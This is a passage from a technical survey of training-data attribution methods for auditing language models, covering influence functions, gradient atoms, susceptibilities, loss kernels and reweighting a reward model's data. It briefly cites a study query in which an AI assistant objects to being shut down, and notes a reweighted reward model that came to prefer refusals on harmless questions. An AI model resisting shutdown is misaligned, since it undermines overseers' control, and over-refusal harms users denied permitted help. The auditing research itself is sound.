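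With EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues computed influences for models of up to 52 billion parameters. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the largest model, the top passages included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence fell to almost nothing when a training passage had the key phrases in the opposite order from the query. They searched only a fraction of the training data and used only the MLP weights.

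EK-FAC still has to recompute the training gradients for every new batch of queries. Storing them instead takes a lot of space, since one gradient of a 1.2-billion-parameter model occupies 4.7 gigabytes (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026, *Select or Project?*). Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which preserves dot products on average. For a large model, this matrix would itself be enormous, so a method called LoGRA uses two small ones per layer, one for the input side and one for the output side.

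In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compress projected gradients further. A projected gradient has one small matrix per layer, and they approximate each matrix by a column times a row. A 32-by-32 matrix then takes 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024. They also keep only the main directions of curvature among the stored gradients. These steps allowed them to search 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. The most accurate version took up about 1.3 terabytes and answered 1,000 queries in 14 minutes once the gradients were stored.

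The accuracy of the scores was tested on GPT-2 small, which takes little enough compute to retrain many times on random subsets of its data. For each subset, the test adds up the scores of the examples in it. Accuracy is the rank correlation between these totals and the outputs of the retrained models, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Correlation with retraining | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
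|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, compact | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| LoRIF, large | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

Comparing activations was the fastest method but nearly useless for predicting the effect of retraining. The gradient dot product and LoGRA use projected gradients of the same size, so the difference between 0.06 and 0.31 comes mostly from the curvature correction. The correction mattered less on a model with 7 billion parameters, where retraining would have taken too much compute. Li, Le and colleagues instead trained that model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the query's target rose. The average rise was 0.41% for the dot product and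 0.55% for LoGRA. The dot product is designed to estimate the effect of a single extra step, which may partly explain the smaller gap.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, drop the correction and compute gradients only for the last four transformer blocks. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight data-centre GPUs. They justify dropping the correction by saying they need only a ranking, not calibrated estimates. This is a weak reason because the correction also changes rankings, as the two-weight example shows. A better defence is that a simple score may work well enough for a particular task, but one has to test that for each task.

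### How accurate the estimates are

Influence functions have a mixed record on language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that they performed poorly in most of the settings tested and attributes earlier successes to the choice of case studies.

Retraining is a noisy standard of comparison because deleting a single document has a tiny effect, and two training runs can differ by more than that just because they started from different random weights. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore treats the trained model as a random draw and studies how the data affect the distribution of possible models. Duplicates are a problem even without noise. Pruthi and colleagues point out that deleting one of several copies may change nothing, even though the copies together matter a great deal.

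Averaging over many runs removes much of the noise. Li, Le and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 examples, deleted 50 of them one at a time, and repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds. The rank correlation between LoRIF's scores and the measured effects of deletion was 0.40. This correlation is high enough to help narrow a search, but too low to establish that any one document caused a behaviour.

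Better curvature estimates should improve attribution. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) compared the exact Hessian with four increasingly crude approximations on tiny networks that classify images of digits, retraining about 5,000 times in each setting. Cruder approximations generally gave worse attribution, and K-FAC gave the worst. The differences between methods shrank as training converged, but every method got worse as the networks got deeper. Whether that trend continues in transformers is unknown.

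*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative method. This is more accurate than using EK-FAC alone and significantly improves attribution. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian by sampling weights near the trained ones. Researchers also use this kind of sampling to compute susceptibilities.

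But some disagreements would remain even if every calculation were exact. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a simple image classifier whose weights have a single best setting, which let them compute the relevant quantities accurately. The ranking by the effect of one training step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by inverse-Hessian influence. Neither ranking is wrong. The first suits an auditor who wants to know what a little more training on a document would do now, while the second comes closer to showing how the model would differ if training had given that document more weight from the start.

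What the auditor measures on the query also matters. In the same experiment, replacing the query's loss with the model's raw score for the answer changed the ranking considerably. An auditor who wants to know why a model prefers "1951" to "1932" could compare the influence on the two answers, which cancels much of what they have in common. Concept Influence replaces the loss with a measure of the concept of interest.

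Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked what the top-ranked examples contain. They trained pairs of GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair saw all the data, and the other saw none of the sentences with a certain property, such as the reflexive pronoun in "The boy hurt himself". If only the first model reliably preferred "himself" to "herself" in such sentences, it had presumably learned the pattern from the sentences withheld from the second. The researchers then tested whether influence scores could find those sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but how often they had the property itself depended on the property, the size of the model and the method.

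A high score is therefore a reason to examine a document and then intervene on it. One option is to delete it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also tests up-weighting the selected examples and rewriting their responses, then tracks the effects throughout fine-tuning.

### Gradient atoms

All of these methods need a query, so an auditor must already know which behaviour to ask about. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) instead looks for recurring patterns in the training gradients, much as an SAE does with activations.

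Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a Google model, on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The fine-tuning changed only 2.2 million added weights, so each example had a gradient of that length. EK-FAC reduced each gradient to 6,800 numbers and divided each number by the square root of its curvature. With this scaling, the dot product of two gradients approximates their influence score. After setting all gradients to the same length, Rosser learned a dictionary of 500 directions, called atoms, such that a few of them approximately reconstruct each gradient:

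$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} \alpha_{ij}\, d_j.$$

Most coefficients α are zero. An atom resembles an SAE feature, but it represents a change to the weights that many training examples would produce rather than a pattern in one layer's activations.

Rosser measured each atom's coherence by averaging the cosine similarities between the original gradients of the 20 examples that used it most. Only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, and five were above 0.5. Those five corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. The atoms grouped examples by type of task rather than topic, so a history question and a science question would tend to share an atom if both required a short factual answer. Bulleted and numbered lists had separate atoms.

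An atom is a direction in weight space, so one can test its effect by adding it to the model's weights or subtracting it. Rosser did this for five atoms, adding and subtracting each at five strengths, and counted how many of 100 replies showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.65 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.20 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
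| Asking for missing input ("refusal") | 0.11 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.10 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.10 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists is strong evidence that this atom controls the behaviour. The falls are harder to interpret because a damaged model may also stop producing lists or yes-or-no answers. Rosser notes that the yes-or-no atom made the model incoherent at high strengths. Small rises are weak evidence because each is the best of ten settings measured on only 100 replies. An atom's coherence was a poor guide to how well it would steer the model.

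The "refusal" in this experiment is a request for missing input, such as "Please provide the input", not a refusal of a harmful request. This matters for auditors, who would want atoms for behaviours such as deception or sabotage. Rosser acknowledges that 5,000 examples may not cover rare behaviours and that most of the 500 atoms are noise or broad mixtures.

### Form over content

Tasks of the same type usually have answers of the same form. Arithmetic questions have short numerical answers, and tests of factual knowledge are often multiple choice. An atom for "arithmetic" could therefore reflect the arithmetic, the form of the answer, or both.

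In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied content and answer format independently. They took five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting a program's output, and rewrote each benchmark's questions in seven answer formats. Two formats asked for a judgement (True/False or Yes/No), four offered a choice among options labelled in different ways, and one required an answer in JSON, a structured data format. The correct answer to a question about the Sydney Harbour Bridge could be "True", "B" or a line of JSON containing "1932".

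This gave 35 datasets, from each of which they used 64 examples. They computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone and compressed it to 16,384 numbers. For datasets A and B, they averaged the cosine similarity $\hat c(A,B)$ over all pairs of examples and corrected for the variation within each dataset:

$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}.$$

Here $c_A$ is the average cosine between different examples within A. The corrected value estimates how well the direction shared by examples in one dataset aligns with the direction shared by examples in the other, so it can be much higher than the similarity of two typical examples.

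Datasets from different benchmarks with the same answer format had a corrected cosine near 0.4. Versions of the same benchmark in two different classes of format had a corrected cosine near 0, no higher than for datasets that shared neither task nor format. The pattern held for eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It was present early in pretraining and persisted through later fine-tuning.

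Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in data that others had selected with LESS, a method that picks fine-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target task. The selected data were the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of three targets. For a multiple-choice target, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool, though this was an increase from only 0.9% to about 3%. Step-by-step reasoning was 2.4 times as common for a target that used it, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for a target with short answers.

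The result is less surprising given what the gradient measures. If the whole answer is "B", the gradient describes how to change the model's parameters to make "B" more likely after that prompt, and much of that change may be the same for any multiple-choice question. Gradients may still contain information about content, because the experiment compares averages over different questions and could miss similarities between particular examples.

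Hinterleitner and colleagues paraphrased about 1,000 training examples, including the answers, and tried to find each original among five candidates with similar wording. Using the full gradient, they succeeded 99.3% of the time. When they paraphrased only the prompt and let the model write a new answer, the success rate fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected by chance. A gradient can identify a close restatement even after most of the words have changed, but it may fail to link a model's own answer to the training example on the same question. The second task is much closer to what an auditor needs. The failure is not conclusive, though, because other training examples may have influenced the new answer more than the one the test counts as correct.

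Kim and colleagues dispute that LESS finds examples of the same skill, but not that it improves benchmark scores, since examples in the right format often do. Their study covers five English question-answering benchmarks, with JSON as the only structured format, and they chose the format classes themselves. They also used plain gradient similarity, so the study doesn't show how far a curvature correction would reduce the effect. Such a correction might help, because it scales down directions that many training examples share.

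Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, tried to make gradient attribution depend less on a text's form. They made five versions of each target example with small changes in wording or layout, then looked for a layer whose gradients were large but varied little between versions. The best layers were always near the middle of the network. The researchers ranked training examples by the gradients of that layer alone and combined this ranking with one based on similarity of meaning.

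The measure of stability was the overlap between the training data selected with each version of the target examples, meaning the examples two selections share as a percentage of all the examples in either. On LLaMA-2-7B, the average overlap was 58.3% for the method and 48.2% for LESS. On Qwen3-4B, it was 48.7% for the method and 40.0% for LESS. Most of the improvement came from choosing the layer. Models trained on the method's selections also did slightly better on average than those trained on LESS's. The method took 21.4 GPU-hours instead of 74.1, largely because it used one checkpoint instead of four.

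This only partly answers Kim and colleagues. Gu and colleagues made minor changes to wording and layout, a milder test than turning a multiple-choice question into a JSON task. Even so, their overlap for mathematics problems on Qwen3-4B was only 21.6%. Auditors can use the stability check with any attribution method. They can reword a query, ask for its answer in another format, and give less weight to documents that rank highly for only one version.

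## Susceptibilities and loss kernels

Susceptibilities and loss kernels use losses at many weight settings near the trained one. Influence functions instead use gradients and curvature at a single setting, usually the final one, and these can predict the loss poorly even a short distance away.

### A flat valley

For example, a model with two weights, a and b, might predict abx for an input x. Its training inputs are x = 1 and x = 2, and the correct output for both is 0. With squared error, the two losses are a²b² and 4a²b². Both are zero whenever b = 0, so the training loss is at its minimum everywhere on the a-axis.

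Suppose training stops at a = 1, b = 0. Both gradients are zero there, so their cosine similarity is undefined. The average loss has a curvature of 5 across the valley and 0 along it, so the Hessian has no inverse. Damping makes it invertible, but the influence score is still zero because the gradients are zero. Yet the two examples depend on the weights in the same way, since the second loss is four times the first for all values of a and b.

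The curvature also depends on where in the valley training stopped. At a = 3, it is 45 instead of 5, even though the model computes the same function.

This is an extreme case, because a language model's loss gradient on a single example is rarely exactly zero. But large networks also have nearly flat directions, and training could have stopped at a different point along them.

### The localized posterior

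To describe the loss around the trained weights w*, one needs a rule for choosing nearby settings. The localized posterior is a probability distribution that favours settings with a low training loss that are also close to w*:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

Here L is the average loss over the n training examples. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly a high loss reduces the probability of a given set of weights, and the localization strength γ sets how tightly the distribution is concentrated near w*. With β = 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior under a prior concentrated near w*. Researchers often use a much smaller β, which lets the samples spread further.

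With nβ = 500 and γ = 100, the samples would typically lie about 0.1 from w* along the valley and 0.02 across it. The two losses would be perfectly correlated over these samples, which correctly reflects how the model treats the two examples.

These methods come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Its main measure of a model's complexity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Roughly speaking, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as ε gets smaller. For an ordinary bowl with d weights, λ is d/2, so a bowl with two weights has λ = 1. The valley has λ = 1/2, because only one direction raises the loss. With angle brackets for an average over the localized posterior, the usual estimate is

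$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big[\langle L\rangle - L(w^*)\big].$$

Nobody can draw samples from the localized posterior of a large network directly. The standard approximation is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at w* and repeats the step

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t.$$

The first term in the brackets lowers the loss on a random batch of m training examples, and the second pulls the weights back towards w*. The last term adds noise, so the weights keep moving through the low-loss region instead of settling at one point. Researchers usually run several chains and record the losses at intervals.

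### Susceptibility as a covariance

A susceptibility measures how the average of some quantity φ(w), called the observable, responds when an example z gets more weight in the training data. Move a small fraction h of the total weight onto z and take it evenly from all the data. The training loss becomes

$$L_h(w) = (1-h)L(w) + h\,\ell_z(w) = L(w) + h\,\big[\ell_z(w) - L(w)\big],$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on z. The relative probability of each weight setting therefore changes by a factor of $\exp(-n\beta h[\ell_z - L])$, which is about $1 - n\beta h[\ell_z - L]$ for small h. Averaging φ with these new probabilities gives

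$$\langle\phi\rangle_h \approx \frac{\langle\phi\rangle - n\beta h\,\langle\phi\,(\ell_z - L)\rangle}{1 - n\beta h\,\langle \ell_z - L\rangle}.$$

Differentiating with respect to h at h = 0 gives

$$-n\beta\,\big[\langle\phi\,(\ell_z-L)\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle \ell_z-L\rangle\big].$$

The expression in brackets is a covariance. Dividing by nβ leaves the susceptibility:

$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_z - L\big].$$

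So one can estimate the effect of changing the training data without changing it, by measuring how φ covaries across the samples with the loss on z minus the training loss. Suppose there are four equally likely samples. At two of them, φ is 1 and the loss on z is 1 below the training loss. At the other two, φ is 3 and the loss on z is 1 above it. The covariance is 1, so the susceptibility is −1. More weight on z would make the first two samples more likely and lower the average of φ below 2.

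The training loss L appears in the formula because putting more weight on z means putting less on the rest of the training data. Without L, an example would get a large score merely because its loss rises whenever the model gets worse at everything.

### One value per attention head

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, chose observables that refer to parts of the network. An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each head C, the observable is the rise in the training loss when only that head's weights vary:

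$$\phi_C(w) = L(w) - L(w^*), \quad\text{with all weights outside } C \text{ fixed.}$$

Apart from a constant factor, the average of this observable is the local learning coefficient of that one head. A token y in context x then has one susceptibility for each of the H heads, and together they form a vector:

$$\eta(x,y) = \big(\chi^{C_1}_{xy}, \ldots, \chi^{C_H}_{xy}\big).$$

This loss-geometry representation has a manageable size. Part of each susceptibility is the same for every token, so Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average. A negative value then means that changes to the head that raise the loss on a token also tend to raise the loss in general, which is expected if the head helps predict that token. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

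The same token can have very different values in different contexts. For one head, the word "to" had mostly positive values in ordinary English sentences and negative ones when it was part of a typesetting command in a mathematical paper.

### The induction circuit and its development

Baker and colleagues tested this on a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Earlier work had identified its induction circuit, a group of heads that together continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. If a document contains "Harbour Bridge" once, the circuit makes "Bridge" more likely the next time "Harbour" appears.

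They computed the vectors for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, patents and legal opinions. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first component explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, and was nearly the same for all heads. It mainly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second component had positive values for the heads in the induction circuit and negative values for the others. It also separated repeated sequences from word endings. The same split between heads appeared in all four models they trained from different random starting points.

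That is good evidence that susceptibilities contain information about how the model works, since the calculation used no information about the circuit. But the second component explained only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and the researchers already knew which heads to look for. In an unfamiliar model, an auditor might not notice such a small component. Baker and colleagues do not expect this kind of analysis to be enough for larger models.

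In the plotted cases, susceptibilities also had almost no correlation with the effect of switching a head off. The researchers take this as a sign that the method provides new information. It also means an auditor cannot use a head's susceptibility to predict the effect of switching that head off.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the same small model through training. They used UMAP, which tries to keep near neighbours together, to plot each token's 16 susceptibilities as a point on a map. After 900 training steps, the map was a thin strip with little sorting by token type. Repeated sequences later separated from the rest as the induction circuit formed. The map also showed a distinct group of spaces and line breaks, which led the researchers to discover a part of the model's computation that involves counting such tokens. The maps from all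 four training runs looked much alike.

UMAP can distort distances and make uneven data look evenly spread, so the researchers relied only on large-scale patterns that also hold in the original 16 dimensions. Discovering the spacing structure is more relevant to auditing than recovering a known circuit, because nobody had labelled the spacing structure in advance. Gordon and colleagues later extended the search and found 510 clusters of tokens.

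### Loss kernels and Bayesian influence

If the observable is the loss on a second example z′, the covariance describes how the model relates two inputs. The loss kernel is

$$K(z,z') = \mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell_z,\; \ell_{z'}\big],$$

and dividing it by the standard deviations of both losses turns it into a correlation between −1 and 1. The Bayesian influence function of z on an observable φ is −Cov[φ, ℓ_z]. With the loss on z′ as the observable, it is just the loss kernel with the opposite sign. It differs from a susceptibility in that z gains weight without any other example losing it. The sign is negative because training more on z tends to lower the loss on z′ when the two losses move together.

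To see the link to ordinary influence, suppose that the training loss is an ordinary bowl around w* and that the samples stay close enough for each example's loss to be nearly a straight line. The sampled weights then have the covariance matrix $(n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, so that

$$K(z,z') \approx g(z)^{\top}\,(n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\, g(z').$$

Apart from a factor of nβ, this is the influence score with damping γ/(nβ). *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* derives the more general result that, for a model with a single well-defined minimum, classical influence is the leading term of Bayesian influence, and damped influence is the leading term when the posterior is localized.

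Sampling should therefore give different results mainly where the losses curve within the sampled region. This happens in the flat valley, where the linear terms are zero and the whole covariance comes from higher-order terms. Where the losses are nearly linear, sampling's advantage is practical, since it needs no approximate Hessian and can include weights that EK-FAC leaves out.

In tests that retrained a small image classifier on random subsets of its data, Bayesian influence predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better for smaller subsets and slightly worse for larger ones. EK-FAC was about five times faster. On a language model with 14 million parameters, Bayesian influence did worse, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of sampling.

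The difference in speed reversed with larger models. For the largest models compared, Bayesian influence scored 400 training passages against 18 queries about 100 times faster than EK-FAC. Retraining at that size would have taken too much compute, so this result concerns only speed. Bayesian influence also needs only one sampling run to give the influence between every pair of tokens. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the most strongly correlated pairs of tokens included "She" and the French "elle", and "3" and "three".

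### What loss kernels group together

Adam and colleagues first tried the loss kernel on a case with a predictable answer. If the losses on two tasks depend on separate weights, their covariance under the localized posterior is exactly zero. They trained a small transformer to do addition and division modulo 97, and gave each operation its own vocabulary to encourage separate mechanisms. Pairs of examples from different tasks had covariances close to zero, and a map based on the kernel put the tasks in separate clusters. The experiment does not prove that the mechanisms were separate, since nobody had worked out how the model did the arithmetic.

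The kernel was then applied to 10,000 photographs and an image classifier. Neighbouring images often shared a category in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Animals were mostly separate from objects, and dogs formed their own cluster.

However, the neighbours depended on γ. They tended to share a colour at γ = 100 and a place in the hierarchy at γ = 1,300. Neither grouping is wrong, but an auditor who tried only one value could draw the wrong conclusion about what the model treats as similar. Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the sampling radius.

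Shared labels caused a more serious distortion. Noise in the weights of the last layer can raise or lower the losses on all images with the same label together. As a result, Adam and colleagues could perfectly recover the labels from an untrained network after ten steps of SGLD, so they ignored links between images with the same label when drawing their map. A language model has a similar last layer, so tokens with the same target could look related merely because of this noise. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in gradients, which reflect the format of an answer more than its content.

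The variance of a single example's loss, K(z, z), could also be used to detect anomalies. Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 training images wrong labels and trained the classifier until it had learned them. The average variance was 2.14 for the mislabelled images and 1.11 for the others, and ranking images by variance identified the mislabelled ones with an AUROC of 0.958. They attribute this to the model needing very precise weights to fit an arbitrary label, so that small changes to the weights raise the loss sharply. However, wrong labels are an easy kind of anomaly to create and perhaps to find.

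### Reweighting a reward model's data

The most practical test so far used susceptibilities to change a model. A reward model scores replies, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. It learns from pairs of replies in which one was the preferred choice. Its loss on a pair is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(r^{+} - r^{-}),$$

where r⁺ and r⁻ are its scores for the chosen and the rejected reply, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). In public datasets, the chosen reply is the longer one 56–63% of the time. Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length.

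RM-Bench measures the problem by comparing correct and incorrect replies in three styles, from short and plain to detailed with headings and lists. On its Easy split, the correct reply is the longer or more heavily formatted one. On Normal, the two replies match in style. On Hard, the incorrect reply is longer or more heavily formatted, so a model that rewards style will often choose it.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026) trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs. The model was right on 87.6% of the Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of the Hard ones, which is worse than guessing. They sampled weights near the trained ones and computed three susceptibilities for each training pair, using the loss on each of the three splits as an observable.

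Patterning runs this calculation backwards. Instead of asking how a change to the data would affect the observables, one specifies the desired change in the observables and solves for the data. Let χ be the matrix with one row per split and one column $\chi_j$ per training pair, and let dμ be the desired change. Pair j gets the weight

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\; \chi_j^{\top}\,(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}\, d\mu.$$

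A pair gains weight if its susceptibilities point in the desired direction. The inverse corrects for the tendency of the three losses to move together. In the small-change theory, the result is the smallest reweighting that produces the desired change. The researchers used dμ = (2, −1, −2), to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard, with a strength of α = 250. About 5.3% of the weights were negative, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected replies for those pairs. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

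They also tried a finer target with 15 observables, one for each split in each of five domains. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
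| Reweighted, 15 observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2). Accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 points, so the model became much less biased but no more accurate overall. Some loss on Easy is expected because a preference for long replies happens to give the right answer there. The gain on Hard was 36.0 points for chat but only 0.3 for code.

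The worst side effect was on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the correct choice is a helpful reply over a refusal. Accuracy on the Easy version of these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang and colleagues suspected that training pairs of the same kind were responsible. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected reply was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had negative weights. Swapping the replies in the negatively weighted pairs had trained the model to prefer the refusal. When they reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3. The gain on Hard was 14.6 points, and the decline on RewardBench 2 stayed the same.

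This is what an auditor would want from data attribution, because the weights identified a class of documents and retraining confirmed that the class caused most of the problem. The case was fairly easy, though, since the researchers could guess from the questions the model got wrong what kind of pair to look for. With 15 observables, the side effect almost disappeared without any manual correction, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

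The method seems to do more than penalize long replies. Its weights correlated only weakly with the difference in length (−0.23). A reweighting based on length alone overcorrected badly, raising accuracy on Hard to 72.0% but cutting it to 46.3% on Easy and lowering the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison once and did not tune the strength of the length correction, so a better one may exist.

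The weights computed with the 9B model also raised accuracy on Hard for other sizes of Gemma 2, by 16.0 points for the 2B model and 13.6 points for the 27B model. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

### The comparison with SteerRM

SteerRM (Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to address the same bias. It identifies SAE features that respond to formatting and suppresses them when the reward model scores a reply, without retraining. Its best gain on Hard was 10.3 points in the main version and 13.2 when the researchers chose the features using samples from RM-Bench. Patterning also used RM-Bench to set its target, so Wang and colleagues consider 13.2 the fairer comparison for their own gain of 14.2.

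These figures do not show which method is better. Both SteerRM results come from reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, while the patterning result comes from Gemma 2 9B. Where the base models match, patterning gained more on Gemma 2 2B (16.0 points against 5.7 for SteerRM), but SteerRM gained more on Llama 3.1 8B (9.2 against 2.8). These comparisons are also uneven, because patterning used weights computed on another model, SteerRM used SAEs made for the model being tested, and the original reward models were trained differently.

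SteerRM takes much less compute to try if suitable SAEs already exist. Patterning required about 2,000 GPU-hours for the susceptibilities, plus a full training run for each target. But Patterning assigns a number to every training pair, which made it possible to trace the side effect, while suppressing SAE features provides no such link to the data.

### Settings, draws and scale

The studies used very different sampling settings.

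| Model | nβ | γ | Chains × draws | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 3 million parameters (Baker and colleagues) | 30 | 300 | 4 × 100 | Training loss as one head varies |
| Image classifier (Adam and colleagues) | 20 | 4,000 | 15 × 500 | Loss on another image |
| Reward model, 9 billion parameters (Wang and colleagues) | 300 | 50,000 | 4 × 100 | Loss on benchmark splits |

There is no established way to choose β and γ. Because they are part of the definition of the localized posterior, changing them changes the quantity being estimated, as the shift from colour to category shows. SGLD adds its own error because, with a fixed step size, it does not sample exactly from the intended distribution. The usual proofs that it converges probably do not apply to neural networks. An auditor should therefore repeat the analysis with several settings and trust mainly the results that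 hold across them.

The number of draws limits how small a correlation one can detect. With 400 independent draws, two unrelated losses would typically show a correlation of about 0.05 by chance. Successive SGLD draws resemble each other, so the real error is larger. This error matters more for a claim about one document than for averages over thousands of examples.

The choice of observable limits what the method can find. Wang and colleagues could specify their target because RM-Bench varies the style of a reply separately from its correctness. To do the same for deception, an auditor would need examples in which honesty varies and little else does. Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, which weakens their evaluation. RewardBench 2 does not fully solve this problem, because they consulted it when choosing the target and its strength.

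The reweighting was also far too large for the small-change theory to guarantee the result. The theory gave a direction for the reweighting, and the researchers found a suitable strength by trial. Retraining showed that the direction was useful for this bias, but other biases would need the same check.

Observables for individual heads are the most expensive, because each head needs its own sampling run. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 on one checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 384 heads. The reward-model study used models of up to 9 billion parameters, with three to fifteen observables that could all share the same samples. An auditor of a much larger model would probably also have to use a few observables that share samples, and give up the detail about individual heads.

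## How gradients and activations are related mathematically

When the weights move only slightly, influence functions, susceptibilities and loss kernels all depend mainly on gradients. A network's gradients are products of activations and errors, so we can work out where representations based on loss geometry and on activations must agree and where they can differ.

### One layer and one token

Most of a transformer's weights are in linear layers, which multiply a vector by a matrix. Suppose that a layer receives the activation a and computes s = Wa, so that $s_j = \sum_i W_{ji}a_i$. Raising the weight $W_{ji}$ changes only $s_j$, at a rate of $a_i$. By the chain rule,

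$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ji}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}\,a_i = \delta_j a_i .$$

The backpropagated error δ measures how fast the loss rises as each output of the layer increases. The whole gradient is the outer product $G = \delta a^{\top}$, a matrix of every entry of δ times every entry of a. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) summarizes this as "gradient = error × input".

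A second example has its own activation a′ and error δ′. Multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up gives

$$\langle G, G'\rangle = \sum_{i,j}\delta_j a_i\,\delta'_j a'_i = (a\cdot a')\,(\delta\cdot\delta').$$

The dot product of two gradients is therefore the dot product of the activations times the dot product of the errors. The gradients' lengths factor in the same way, so their cosine similarity is also the product of the activations' and errors' cosine similarities. Gradients are at right angles whenever the activations are, whatever the targets. If the activations are identical, the gradients' cosine similarity equals that of the errors.

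This factoring also saves memory. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a gradient with a million entries, but a and δ together have 2,000. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses this factoring, called the "ghost dot-product", to compare every pair of examples in a batch after a single backward pass, without forming any individual gradient. The dot product for a whole network is the sum of the products for its layers.

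Influence scores keep the same structure under the K-FAC approximation. With A and S again holding the average products of activations and of errors, the undamped score for one layer and one token is

$$(a^{\top}A^{-1}a')\,(\delta^{\top}S^{-1}\delta').$$

The curvature correction thus adjusts both similarities, giving less weight to directions in which activations or errors are large across the training data.

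### From one token to a whole text

A language model applies the same weights at every position, so the gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens, $G = \sum_t \delta_t a_t^{\top}$. Comparing two texts then means comparing every token of one with every token of the other:

$$\langle G, G'\rangle = \sum_{t,\,t'} (a_t\cdot a'_{t'})\,(\delta_t\cdot\delta'_{t'}).$$

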